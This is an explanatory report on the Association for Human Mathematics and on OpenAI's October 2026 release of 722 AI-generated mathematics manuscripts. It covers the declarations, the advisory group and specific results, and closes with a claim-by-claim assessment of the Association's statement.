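# The Association for Human Mathematics and OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI-generated mathematics

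## Events before October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. The next day the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a membership body less than a month old, rejected the idea that the release advances mathematics and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Over the previous five months, OpenAI's systems had gone from solving one famous problem to solving more than a hundred.

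### How a mathematical result becomes accepted

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has yet answered. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public online list that marks each as open or solved. Quanta Magazine counted 111 problems on the list that changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these problems years earlier, and the change only recorded that somebody had found or checked the old proof. The label "open" therefore means that Bloom knows of no solution. Bloom also had to interpret some questions that Erdős had worded ambiguously.

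A mathematician who solves such a problem usually writes a paper and posts it as a preprint, a manuscript that anyone can read before a journal has examined it. Almost every modern mathematics paper is free to read on the server arXiv (Sloman, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, 2026). The author also sends the paper to a journal, whose editor asks specialists to look for errors and judge whether the work deserves publication. This process, called peer review, can take many months in mathematics because the reviewer has to follow the argument line by line. Meanwhile, the author gives talks, other people find shorter proofs of the same result, and later papers cite and build on it. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, write in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that the process ideally ends with a textbook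 version that a graduate student, or even an undergraduate, can study.

A proof makes a result certain and lets a reader see why it is true. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) name both among the values they want mathematicians to preserve.

Software can now do much of the work of checking proofs. In the programming language Lean, a person or an AI system can write a formal proof, which is detailed enough for a computer to check every step. Scientific American wrote that a Lean certificate "all but guarantees" correctness. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that humans must still confirm that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove. In Lean's main library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives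 zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A careless translation can therefore produce a theorem that is true in Lean but does not answer the original question.

A Lean check does not show whether a result is new, whose ideas it rests on, or whether anyone can learn from it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who worked with AI models on the equations of fluid flow, had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August 2026. But he described the first AI-written proof he received in that project as "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta Magazine.

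Automatic checking also draws AI companies to the subject. A company can generate vast numbers of problems, have a computer check the attempted proofs, and use the results as feedback for training. The Leiden Declaration adds that this strategy often rests on the assumption that skill at proving theorems will carry over to reasoning in general.

### From one problem to ten

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the unit-distance problem, which Erdős had posed about 80 years earlier. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given some number of points in a plane. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, and the model disproved this. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had once tried and failed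 to disprove the conjecture, was among those impressed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* soon listed five papers by other researchers that followed from the disproof, including one showing that another well-known conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers, is false. Researchers can evidently build on AI-generated ideas, at least when the ideas come one at a time.

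The Leiden Declaration came out on 2 June. Work on it began in September 2025, before the unit-distance result that many readers thought it was answering. Around 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met that month at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, and a working group of 16 spent the following eight months on the text. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI who helped to organise the meeting, told Leiden University (2026) that the participants agreed on the main points despite disagreeing on a good deal else. The International Mathematical Union, the field's worldwide body, endorsed the declaration.

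Most of the declaration consists of practical recommendations. Mathematicians should disclose which automated tools they used, actively look for and credit the earlier work that a tool drew on, and take full responsibility for correctness. Credit should go only to humans. Professional organisations should insist that results still appear in peer-reviewed venues, because a press release or blog post cannot replace scrutiny by other mathematicians. They should also oppose the use of authors' work as training data without consent, and support research laboratories that are independent of industry funding. Governments should regulate AI companies and fund public computing. The working group asks the companies to meet the standards that mathematicians expect of colleagues and to let employees speak openly about corporate policy.

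The Leiden Declaration leaves each mathematician to decide whether to use AI, and asks people to consider whether a smaller or non-commercial tool would do. Jeremy Avigad's Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, at Carnegie Mellon University, endorsed the declaration in July and called its recommendations "intentionally modest".

Around 1 August OpenAI published ten more results. The company chose problems where, it said, nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. The results included new limits on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture (about whether a certain algebraic object determines the group it comes from), and sharper bounds on the size of error-correcting codes. An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's forthcoming model, found the arguments. Humans prepared the manuscripts with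 the model's help, and it then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

OpenAI put the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, Senén Barro Ameneiro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, accepted the results as sound. He objected to the cost figure because OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems the model tried and failed to solve, or what those failures cost. He compared this to a lottery winner who mentions only the price of the winning ticket, but said it did not make the proofs less valuable.

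In the same announcement, OpenAI expressed respect for the Leiden signatories but disagreed with them about authorship. The Leiden group wants only humans to receive credit, while the company argued that a human name on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof was produced. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the ten proofs, which partly met the Leiden group's request. There were still complaints afterwards about missing credit to earlier mathematicians.

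### The Navier–Stokes solution

The next announcement concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids and are used in aircraft design and weather prediction. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether the equations can produce a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The official wording contains four statements. Proving A or B would show that the flow stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down.

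On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. In its solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. Several terms in the equations become very large, but they cancel so exactly that the force needed to keep the motion going remains smooth.

OpenAI began training the model behind the proof on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the new model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 copies of the model, working together as agents, first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The researchers then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful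 findings from one group of agents to another. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

People supplied the question and much of the strategy. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had shown how to stack an infinite series of well-behaved solutions so that the combination develops a singularity. The combined force in their version was too rough to meet the conditions of the prize, and Quanta Magazine describes a smooth force as the remaining hurdle. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had just overcome that hurdle for the Euler equations, also with AI models, and OpenAI recognises their priority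 there. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned of from their unpublished work, perhaps even through their private use of its coding tool, and that OpenAI denies having seen any of that work before its release.

The European Mathematical Society was the first institution to react, in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) of 10 September. It joined in "admiration and celebration" and called the solution a milestone. It also named the earlier mathematicians whose strategy the proof follows, and said it was a major problem that nobody outside OpenAI could use the model.

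### The Fields medallists and the Association

A day later, 25 Fields medallists published their declaration after discussing it among themselves for about a week. Tao regretted that they had not consulted widely, as the Leiden group had, but the signatories thought the matter too urgent to wait. Tao's signature was notable because he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before. Howlett writes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had become more concerned.

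The medallists argue that solving a famous problem mattered because existing methods had failed, so a solution was a sure sign of a new idea, which mathematicians would then spend years studying. Solutions were a proxy for the real goal, which the medallists call "conceptual understanding and insight". An AI company that treats problems as a benchmark can solve them without achieving that goal. The medallists argue that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could even do harm, by using up the problems that help students and new ideas develop. They also object to rushed announcements that lack a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, and they point out that an idea conceived by AI needs willing mathematicians to develop it before it can become part of the subject.

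The declaration is forcefully worded but makes few demands. The medallists grant that AI could speed up genuine mathematical study. They call on mathematicians, AI companies and society to address the problem urgently, but don't specify how. The lack of specific demands probably helped the declaration spread. It had more than 7,000 signatures by 18 September, according to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians debate AI.

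Not all mathematicians agreed. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, did not sign and published his reasons. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in one of the two responses on Proofs and Prompts that the objections "will not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding. They did so, for instance, when they accepted computer-assisted proofs, or the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and is too much for any one person to fully absorb. He saw nothing necessarily wrong if a group of people had to interpret what an AI system produces.

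The AHM announced itself on 12 September, the day after the declaration and four days after the Navier–Stokes news, but Howlett reports that the effort was already under way. In its founding notice, the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) said its main goal was to protect mathematics and its practitioners "from the jaws of AI companies". It set up working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies, and charges no fees.

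The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) asks more of its members than either declaration requires of its signatories. Members publicly promise not to work for AI companies and not to publish AI-generated text, and they can also promise to keep AI out of their research. Signatories of the Leiden Declaration accept a set of norms but can still consult for an AI company that respects them, and signatories of the medallists' text need not change anything. The AHM also objects to AI tools themselves, which it calls "a fundamental threat to scientific practice and mathematical understanding" on its website. The Leiden group worries mostly about how people use and publicise the technology, and the medallists about the aims of the companies that build it. The AHM is also concerned about harm outside mathematics, as was the Leiden group, which had already warned of complicity in warfare, mass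 surveillance and environmental damage.

The AHM, which requires a stricter commitment than the medallists' declaration, had 1,008 members on 21 October, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). That was roughly an eighth of the number who had signed the declaration a month earlier. This fraction does not show how many signatories agree with the AHM, because joining can mean losing a job offer, a risk that signing the declaration does not carry.

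### The Advisory Group

On 21 September OpenAI told mathematicians that the model it had been training since 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. It also told them it was working with an independent panel to decide how to announce the results, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, which shares the panel's name.

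OpenAI had wanted something slightly different. It had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They proposed instead to form a group of their own, OpenAI agreed, and they invited the remaining members themselves, as the group recounts on its website, AGMAI. Its nine members are:

- François Charles (École normale supérieure, Paris)
- Camillo De Lellis (Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton, and Gran Sasso Science Institute)
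- Timothy Gowers (Collège de France and Cambridge)
- Martin Hairer (EPFL, Lausanne, and Imperial College London)
- Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley and the Simons Institute)
- Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford and the Isaac Newton Institute)
- Ravi Vakil (Stanford)
- Edward Witten (Institute for Advanced Study)
- Melanie Matchett Wood (Harvard)

Three of them, Gowers, Hairer and Witten, have won the Fields Medal. Of those three, only Hairer was among the 25 who issued the declaration. Tillmann, a vice president of the International Mathematical Union, wrote the union's endorsement of the Leiden Declaration.

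The members are unpaid, offer advice to any AI company whose models matter to mathematics, and publish their recommendations, but they have no power over what a company then does. A day after the announcement, Hairer (2026) wrote *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* to answer what he called a torrent of misinformation. He explained that OpenAI had made its approach in response to the medallists' declaration. The Institute for Advanced Study provides the group's technical, legal and communications support, and the members have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

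Hairer acknowledged that nine people could not represent the whole range of opinion among mathematicians, and that the companies might ignore the advice or use it for publicity. He joined because he found the scholarship in recent AI releases "abject" and didn't see how mathematicians could keep complaining about it if they refused to answer when a company asked how to do better. Replying under Hairer's post, Jérôme Buzzi doubted that the companies lacked advice, arguing that they could easily have hired academics to teach them the field's standards if they had been interested.

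On a plain reading, the rules of the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) bar its members from following Hairer onto the Advisory Group. The promise on the AHM's *Members* page rules out "consultation" for commercial AI companies, with no exception for unpaid work. The Advisory Group asked mathematicians for their views through a public form and issued its recommendations on 29 September. OpenAI released the manuscripts one week later and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice.

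## OpenAI's release and its reasons

At 6 p.m. New York time on 6 October, OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and track changes. It sorted them into 372 families of related results. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the model that wrote them had also produced the Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier.

### What the manuscripts contain

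The manuscripts cover most broad areas of mathematics. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, the study of finite structures such as networks. The families vary a good deal in importance. In one, the model found a way to multiply very large whole numbers in fewer steps than many researchers had thought possible. In another, it found that 21 moves are enough for a player to complete a snake of six squares in a game a little like noughts and crosses.

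Some families contain progress on a question but not a full answer. One well-known problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Seven colours are enough, and mathematicians have known since 2018 that four are too few. The model proved that five are also too few, so the answer is now either six or seven.

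*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 families (about 234) and to have solved special cases of another 27% (about 100). In 78 families, the model found a counterexample, a single case that disproves a conjecture. Most of the others contain general proofs, which have to cover every case.

Some early reactions missed these distinctions. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that each of the 722 papers solved a famous open problem, which is more than OpenAI claimed. But he had good reason to be impressed, because five of the papers answered questions he had worked on without success in the 1990s and early 2000s. *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (Häggström, 2026) lists these five, which are on percolation, the theory of how connected paths form in random networks.

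About 42% of the results, or roughly 156 families, came with a complete Lean proof. The rest had a manuscript but no full computer check. In the repository's README, OpenAI said the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". It promised to fix errors quickly and to add Lean proofs as it obtained them. Leech and colleagues note that by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

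OpenAI also keeps every earlier version of the papers public and gives each paper its own citation block. A mathematician who builds on a result needs to know which version of the proof they relied on.

### How the model produced them

OpenAI told Scientific American that almost all of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports this and contrasts it with the 10,000 agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof.

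One exception was a result about the Riemann zeta function, described below, whose write-up a human edited to make it easier to read. The other was the model's proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a class of especially symmetric geometric objects. The Hodge conjecture is another of the Millennium Prize Problems.

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription service. Leech and colleagues estimate that this cost between $100 and $1,000 per result, but stress that the estimate is very rough. At that rate, all 372 results would have cost between $37,000 and $372,000.

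The average cost per result leaves out the thousands of problems on which the model failed. OpenAI's August cost figure also left out failures, but this time the company published the number of problems it had tried, about 4,000. If failures cost as much as successes on average, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, excluding the cost of training the model. That is at most the same order of magnitude as what OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem alone.

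Outsiders can check the claim about single prompts in only a few cases. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts for ten results, along with a summary of the model's reasoning on each. The summaries condense the model's attempts and are not a full record, so Leech and colleagues object to the name "reasoning traces", which OpenAI uses in the repository. In its announcement, the company calls them summaries, which is more accurate. A summary can help readers see where an idea came from, but it can also leave out false starts and any earlier paper that the model drew on.

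### The Riemann zeta function

Probably the most celebrated result concerns prime numbers. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and mathematicians want to know how far off the estimate can be.

The answer depends on the Riemann zeta function, which takes a complex number (a number with a real part and an imaginary part) and returns another. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, called its zeros. Some are easy to locate. The others all have a real part between 0 and 1, so on a graph they lie in a vertical strip. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeros in this strip all lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. The further a zero lies from that line, the more irregular the primes can be.

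Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin sliver along each edge of the strip, and the slivers narrowed towards nothing higher up. The model proved in a 199-page paper that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros in the strip are symmetric about its centre line, so none of them has a real part below 1/8 either. Together, these bounds rule out zeros in a quarter of the strip at every height.

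For primes, the result means the count below a large number *x* differs from the prediction by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). There are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80, for example, and the error in predicting that count is now known to be at most around 10^70, ignoring smaller factors. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is only around 10^40. The model's result is much weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but far stronger than anything known before.

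The paper also covers the Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and describe primes in regular sequences, such as primes whose last digit is 7. The proof rules out "Siegel zeros", which are hypothetical zeros of these functions. Many theorems about primes had been weaker because nobody could show that Siegel zeros do not exist.

OpenAI supplied a Lean proof. Its central statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, so it is fairly easy to check that the computer verified the right theorem. According to its own description, the model's main contribution was making two existing methods compatible. It also introduced a new sieve, a technique for filtering out unwanted numbers.

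Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis itself in November with Anthropic's model Claude. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) calls that proof "Amazing!" and adds that the goal is still to understand it.

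OpenAI's result was therefore the best known for less than two months. But the Riemann hypothesis concerns only the zeta function, so proving it does not by itself replace what the October paper established about the *L*-functions. The paper's methods may also be useful elsewhere. Four other papers in the October release cite the result, and Leech and colleagues point to a follow-up paper that appeared within days.

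### Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists, which means that no computer program can answer the question correctly for every equation, however long it runs.

Mathematicians then asked the same question about fractions. The 1970 theorem does not settle it, because allowing fractions changes which equations have solutions. For example, 2*x* = 1 has a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers. The natural approach was to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions using only statements of the form "this equation has a solution". With such a description, a procedure for fractions would also work for whole numbers, which is impossible. But nobody could find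 one that worked.

OpenAI's model reached the same negative answer for fractions without needing one. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new theorems from the release, both about number theory related to elliptic curves. No one had independently confirmed either theorem when Leech and colleagues wrote about them, and an error in either could invalidate the main result. Anyone who wants to understand the proof also has to study two other papers that are just as new.

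### The Unique Games conjecture

The third example, from computer science, is the problem of splitting a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best split. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that always achieves at least about 87.8% of the largest possible number of links, and researchers have wondered since then whether a fast method could do better.

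In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would explain why nobody had. He considered puzzles in which the solver colours each point of a network from a fixed set of colours. Each link has a rule by which the colour at either end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, the solver can easily find one by choosing a colour for one point, following the links to colour the others, and starting again with a different colour if the rules clash.

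Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard once a few rules conflict. With enough colours, for example, no fast method should be able to tell whether 99% of a puzzle's rules can hold together or at most 1% can.

The model proved this by constructing a quick way to turn any problem in 3-SAT, a standard type of logic problem, into one of Khot's puzzles. If the 3-SAT problem has a solution, nearly all of the puzzle's rules can be satisfied at once, and if it has none, hardly any can. So anyone who could quickly tell the two kinds of puzzle apart could also quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class called NP. Whether that is possible is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

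It follows that no fast method can beat the 1995 method's guarantee unless P equals NP. The same family of papers includes a direct proof of that limit and a proof of a similar one for finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. For that problem, a simple method finds a set at most twice as large as necessary, and no fast method can guarantee a fixed improvement on that factor unless P equals NP.

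The result matters because researchers had spent two decades proving theorems that assumed Khot's conjecture, and those theorems now hold without that assumption. OpenAI provided a Lean proof and a reasoning summary for this family.

### How often the model succeeded

Dividing 372 families by about 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9%. This is only a rough guide, because the two numbers count different things. OpenAI gave the model problems, then grouped its answers into families afterwards. The Unique Games family contains papers on at least four questions that a researcher might have listed separately. Some other papers may exist only to support a proof elsewhere in the release.

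The rate would instead be about 18% if each of the 722 manuscripts answered a separate problem, or about 6% if only the families with a claimed full solution were counted.

The rate also depends on how hard the problems were. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but a lower rate on a harder list doesn't necessarily mean that the model did worse. In August, *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026) repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten solutions it published that month, which would be a rate of 2%. Even if the rumour is right, that rate would be for a different model on a different set of problems.

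The release contains apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is 18%, twice the overall rate, which suggests that the model did not succeed only on the easier questions. Mathematicians might rank the problems differently, and important problems are not necessarily difficult, but many people have usually already tried to solve the most important open problems.

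Roughly nine out of ten problems did not lead to a published family, so a mathematician who put a hard question to this model could not count on an answer. The 9% rate also makes the problems a useful test for a company developing models, because it leaves plenty of room to measure improvement in later models.

### Why OpenAI tests models on open problems

OpenAI had explained its interest in research mathematics months earlier. In February it ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contrasts these with competition questions, which often need only a short answer. A research problem requires a complete argument within a specialised field, and that argument is hard to check without an expert.

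Unsolved problems make an even stricter test because, unlike old exam questions, they have no existing solution that a model could have memorised during training. When a model solves one, the achievement is also easy to explain to anyone who knows how long people had been trying.

The company also sees mathematics as a test of more general abilities. When it announced the unit-distance result in May, OpenAI emphasised that the model was general-purpose. Its researchers had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at that problem. If such a model can sustain a long and original argument, OpenAI has some reason to hope it could do the same in other sciences.

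In October OpenAI added that it wants to give scientists the most capable models available, and that it needs to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop those tools faster. It took this position even though its advisers had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

This is a good reason to test models on difficult mathematics, but it may not require 4,000 open problems. A smaller sample could also have shown that the model was far ahead of its predecessors, although a larger one gives a more precise measure and covers more fields. Most of the benefit of solving the additional problems has to come from the solutions themselves, so OpenAI's case also depends on what it did with them.

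### Why it published the results, and kept the model

OpenAI published the release 15 days after its September announcement. The Unique Games paper is dated 23 September, the zeta-function paper 30 September, and the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem the day of the release.

In its announcement, OpenAI said it wanted the results to "push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics". It presented the compute figures, reasoning summaries and number of attempts as contributions to scientific openness. It did not argue separately for publishing immediately, but these aims count against a long delay, since others cannot build on a theorem they have not seen.

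After the September announcement, mathematicians knew that OpenAI had solved more than 100 problems, but they could not know which ones until the release. A doctoral student might have spent the intervening weeks on a question that the company had already answered. Waiting until every paper had a complete Lean proof and a polished explanation could have prolonged that uncertainty for months. This is probably the best argument for OpenAI's timing, and it applies even if the manuscripts were hard to read.

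OpenAI partly conceded that the speed of the release had hurt the quality of the papers. It promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases. These help readers learn from a proof and see whose work it builds on. The company also said it was still looking for a community-run alternative to GitHub that would meet its advisers' guidelines.

OpenAI said it would fund workshops, conferences and special programmes about major results produced by AI, and did not claim that publishing the papers would be enough for mathematicians to understand them. Ten days later it pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation, which Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents as a response to the criticism. On this view, the model finds a proof and people then work out its meaning, with some financial help from the company.

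The announcement gives much less detail about why OpenAI kept the model internal. OpenAI said that it was "working to responsibly release" the model, but gave no date and did not describe what remained to be done. The wording suggests concern about safety, and a company can reasonably want to test a powerful system before releasing it. Without details, though, mathematicians could not judge how long they would have to wait, or whether OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the delay. In the meantime, only OpenAI could ask the model new questions.

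### Replies to the critics

In its statement of 7 October, the AHM (2026) rejected "OpenAI's assertion that this release advances our subject". OpenAI's wording was a little more cautious. It called the results "progress", but described the larger benefit, further progress in mathematics, as something it wanted to happen.

The announcement came out before the AHM's statement, so it is not a reply, but it indicates where the two sides disagree. The AHM wants science to centre on human understanding. OpenAI also says that understanding matters, and offers to pay for work on it, but it treats a correct answer as valuable before anyone has understood it. For example, a mathematician can use the Unique Games theorem to complete an older result that assumed it was true, without understanding the proof. Someone who hoped the proof would explain why these problems are so hard may have to wait for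 others to study it.

Later in October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to angry mathematicians by acknowledging that AI was disrupting their field but saying that the work must continue, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians*. His position leaves little room for compromise with the AHM.

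## The Association's statement, claim by claim

The AHM's Communications Working Group issued its statement on 7 October, the day after OpenAI's release. It is four short paragraphs and contains no individual names. A day later, it was still the only entry on AHM's *Statements* page (2026).

The working group writes as "we" but often speaks of "mathematicians" in general. The AHM had 808 members at about that time, 532 of them in the AI-free caucus, according to its *Membership commitment*. The working group does not mention a vote, so it is hard to know how many members would have endorsed every sentence of the statement.

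Terence Tao reposted the AHM text on his blog the same day. He labelled it a guest post, which on his blog does not imply endorsement, and neither praised nor criticised it. His only other remark was that AI had converted the file format. When he does support a text, he says so openly. In September, he introduced the Fields medallists' declaration by writing that he was "proud" to be one of its first signatories. He has also posted, with the same kind of guest label, AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by nine mathematicians who chose to advise OpenAI, contrary to the AHM's main demand.

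### The lawsuits

The statement opens with a factual claim. OpenAI, the AHM writes, is defending lawsuits over "illegal plagiarism, copyright infringement, and trademark dilution".

The AHM names no case, but several newspapers have brought suits that fit its claim. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the New York Daily News and seven other papers followed in April 2024. Both complaints allege copyright infringement and trademark dilution, the weakening of a famous name, in this case by attributing invented articles to it. In April 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed some of the lesser claims but allowed the main copyright claims and the Daily News group's dilution claim to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

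The phrase "illegal plagiarism" is confusing because American law does not forbid plagiarism, the use of someone else's words or ideas without credit, as such. Copyright protects the words of a mathematics paper but not the idea behind a proof. The outcome of these lawsuits therefore would not settle whether a company treated mathematicians badly by the profession's standards, or whether the theorems it published are correct and properly credited.

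The AHM could have cited an example that bears directly on how OpenAI treats mathematicians' work, instead of the lawsuits, which mostly show that the company has other opponents. Scientific American reported that the key step in one of OpenAI's August results combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, which the company seemed to overlook in its first announcement. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

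### What OpenAI released, and whether anyone asked for it

The AHM describes the manuscripts as "purporting to contain solutions to a number of high-profile problems". The problems are high-profile, and "purporting" was a fair word for most of the papers. OpenAI had Lean proofs for the main results of only 300 of the 719 manuscripts, or 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. That percentage is a share of manuscripts, so the number of result families with a Lean proof could be higher or lower than 156.

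By 8 October OpenAI had removed three papers because of a sign error, which would account for the difference between 719 and the original 722. "Purporting" is too weak for the zeta-function and Unique Games theorems, which have Lean proofs. But the AHM wrote within a day of the release, and Leech and colleagues noted that even on 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

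The AHM then writes, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It gives no evidence for this claim about a very large group of people. The claim is probably true in a narrow sense, since OpenAI ran the problems to evaluate its own model. But many open problems are famous because mathematicians published them in the hope that somebody would solve them, and mathematicians who try to solve one usually do so without being asked.

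The sentence is a valid criticism only if mathematicians would have said no had OpenAI asked them, which is a stronger claim. The Advisory Group's September consultation doesn't show whether they would have. More than 600 people replied, but the group had asked how AI companies should release results responsibly.

### The appeal to the Advisory Group

The AHM then uses OpenAI's advisers to argue against the company. This is the most detailed part of the statement, and it contains three claims that need to be checked separately.

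The AHM says that OpenAI "has claimed to derive its legitimacy" from the Advisory Group. OpenAI never put it that way. In its announcement of 6 October, it said that it had been consulting the group "to develop best practices" and had drawn on the group's advice about how to release the results, but it did not say that the group had approved the release. OpenAI presumably hoped that mentioning an independent panel of eminent mathematicians in the second paragraph would make readers trust it more, so the AHM's interpretation of its motives is reasonable, even though the wording misreports what OpenAI said. The group had been careful not to lend OpenAI any authority, writing on its home page that the responsibility for a company's decisions "will rest with that company".

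The AHM also says, accurately, that the group opened its advice by telling AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. In the first paragraph of *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI writes "we do not endorse this practice" and asks the companies to stop. The group was worried about "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field", as Constantin quotes it. If only a company's own staff can use the strongest model, other mathematicians have to compete with it without access.

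The third claim is that OpenAI ignored "the central premise of the Advisory Group's position". The AHM leaves out an important part of that position. After asking companies to stop, AGMAI set out three principles, the first of which is that a company that has produced significant results should responsibly release them "as soon as possible". The group explained that it had written its recommendations for a world in which companies were already testing these problems, although "ideally, they would not do so". The group would therefore have preferred that companies stop, but its recommendations don't depend on that request, and most of them would have been unnecessary if the companies had complied.

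The group also knew that a large release was coming. On 21 September OpenAI had announced that its model had already resolved more than 100 open problems, and the group described its current task as advising on the release of "a large number of significant results". It recommended that when many results come out at once, the company publish a document covering all of them and explaining how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve, but the group did not ask for a slower release.

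So there are two things the AHM might be accusing OpenAI of, and the Advisory Group's advice supports only one of them.

One practice at issue is OpenAI's testing of hard problems on a private model. The group did object to this, but only on 29 September, at least eight days after the model had passed 100 solutions, so the earlier testing did not ignore its request. Some testing may have continued afterwards. The zeta-function paper is dated 30 September and the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem 6 October, though these could be the dates of the write-ups and not of the discoveries. OpenAI was clearer about its plans. In the announcement that mentions the group's advice, it said it was important to "continue to evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics". This refusal is the AHM's best evidence. "Ignoring" is not quite the right word, because OpenAI gave its reasons, but it did not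 acknowledge that its advisers had asked for the opposite.

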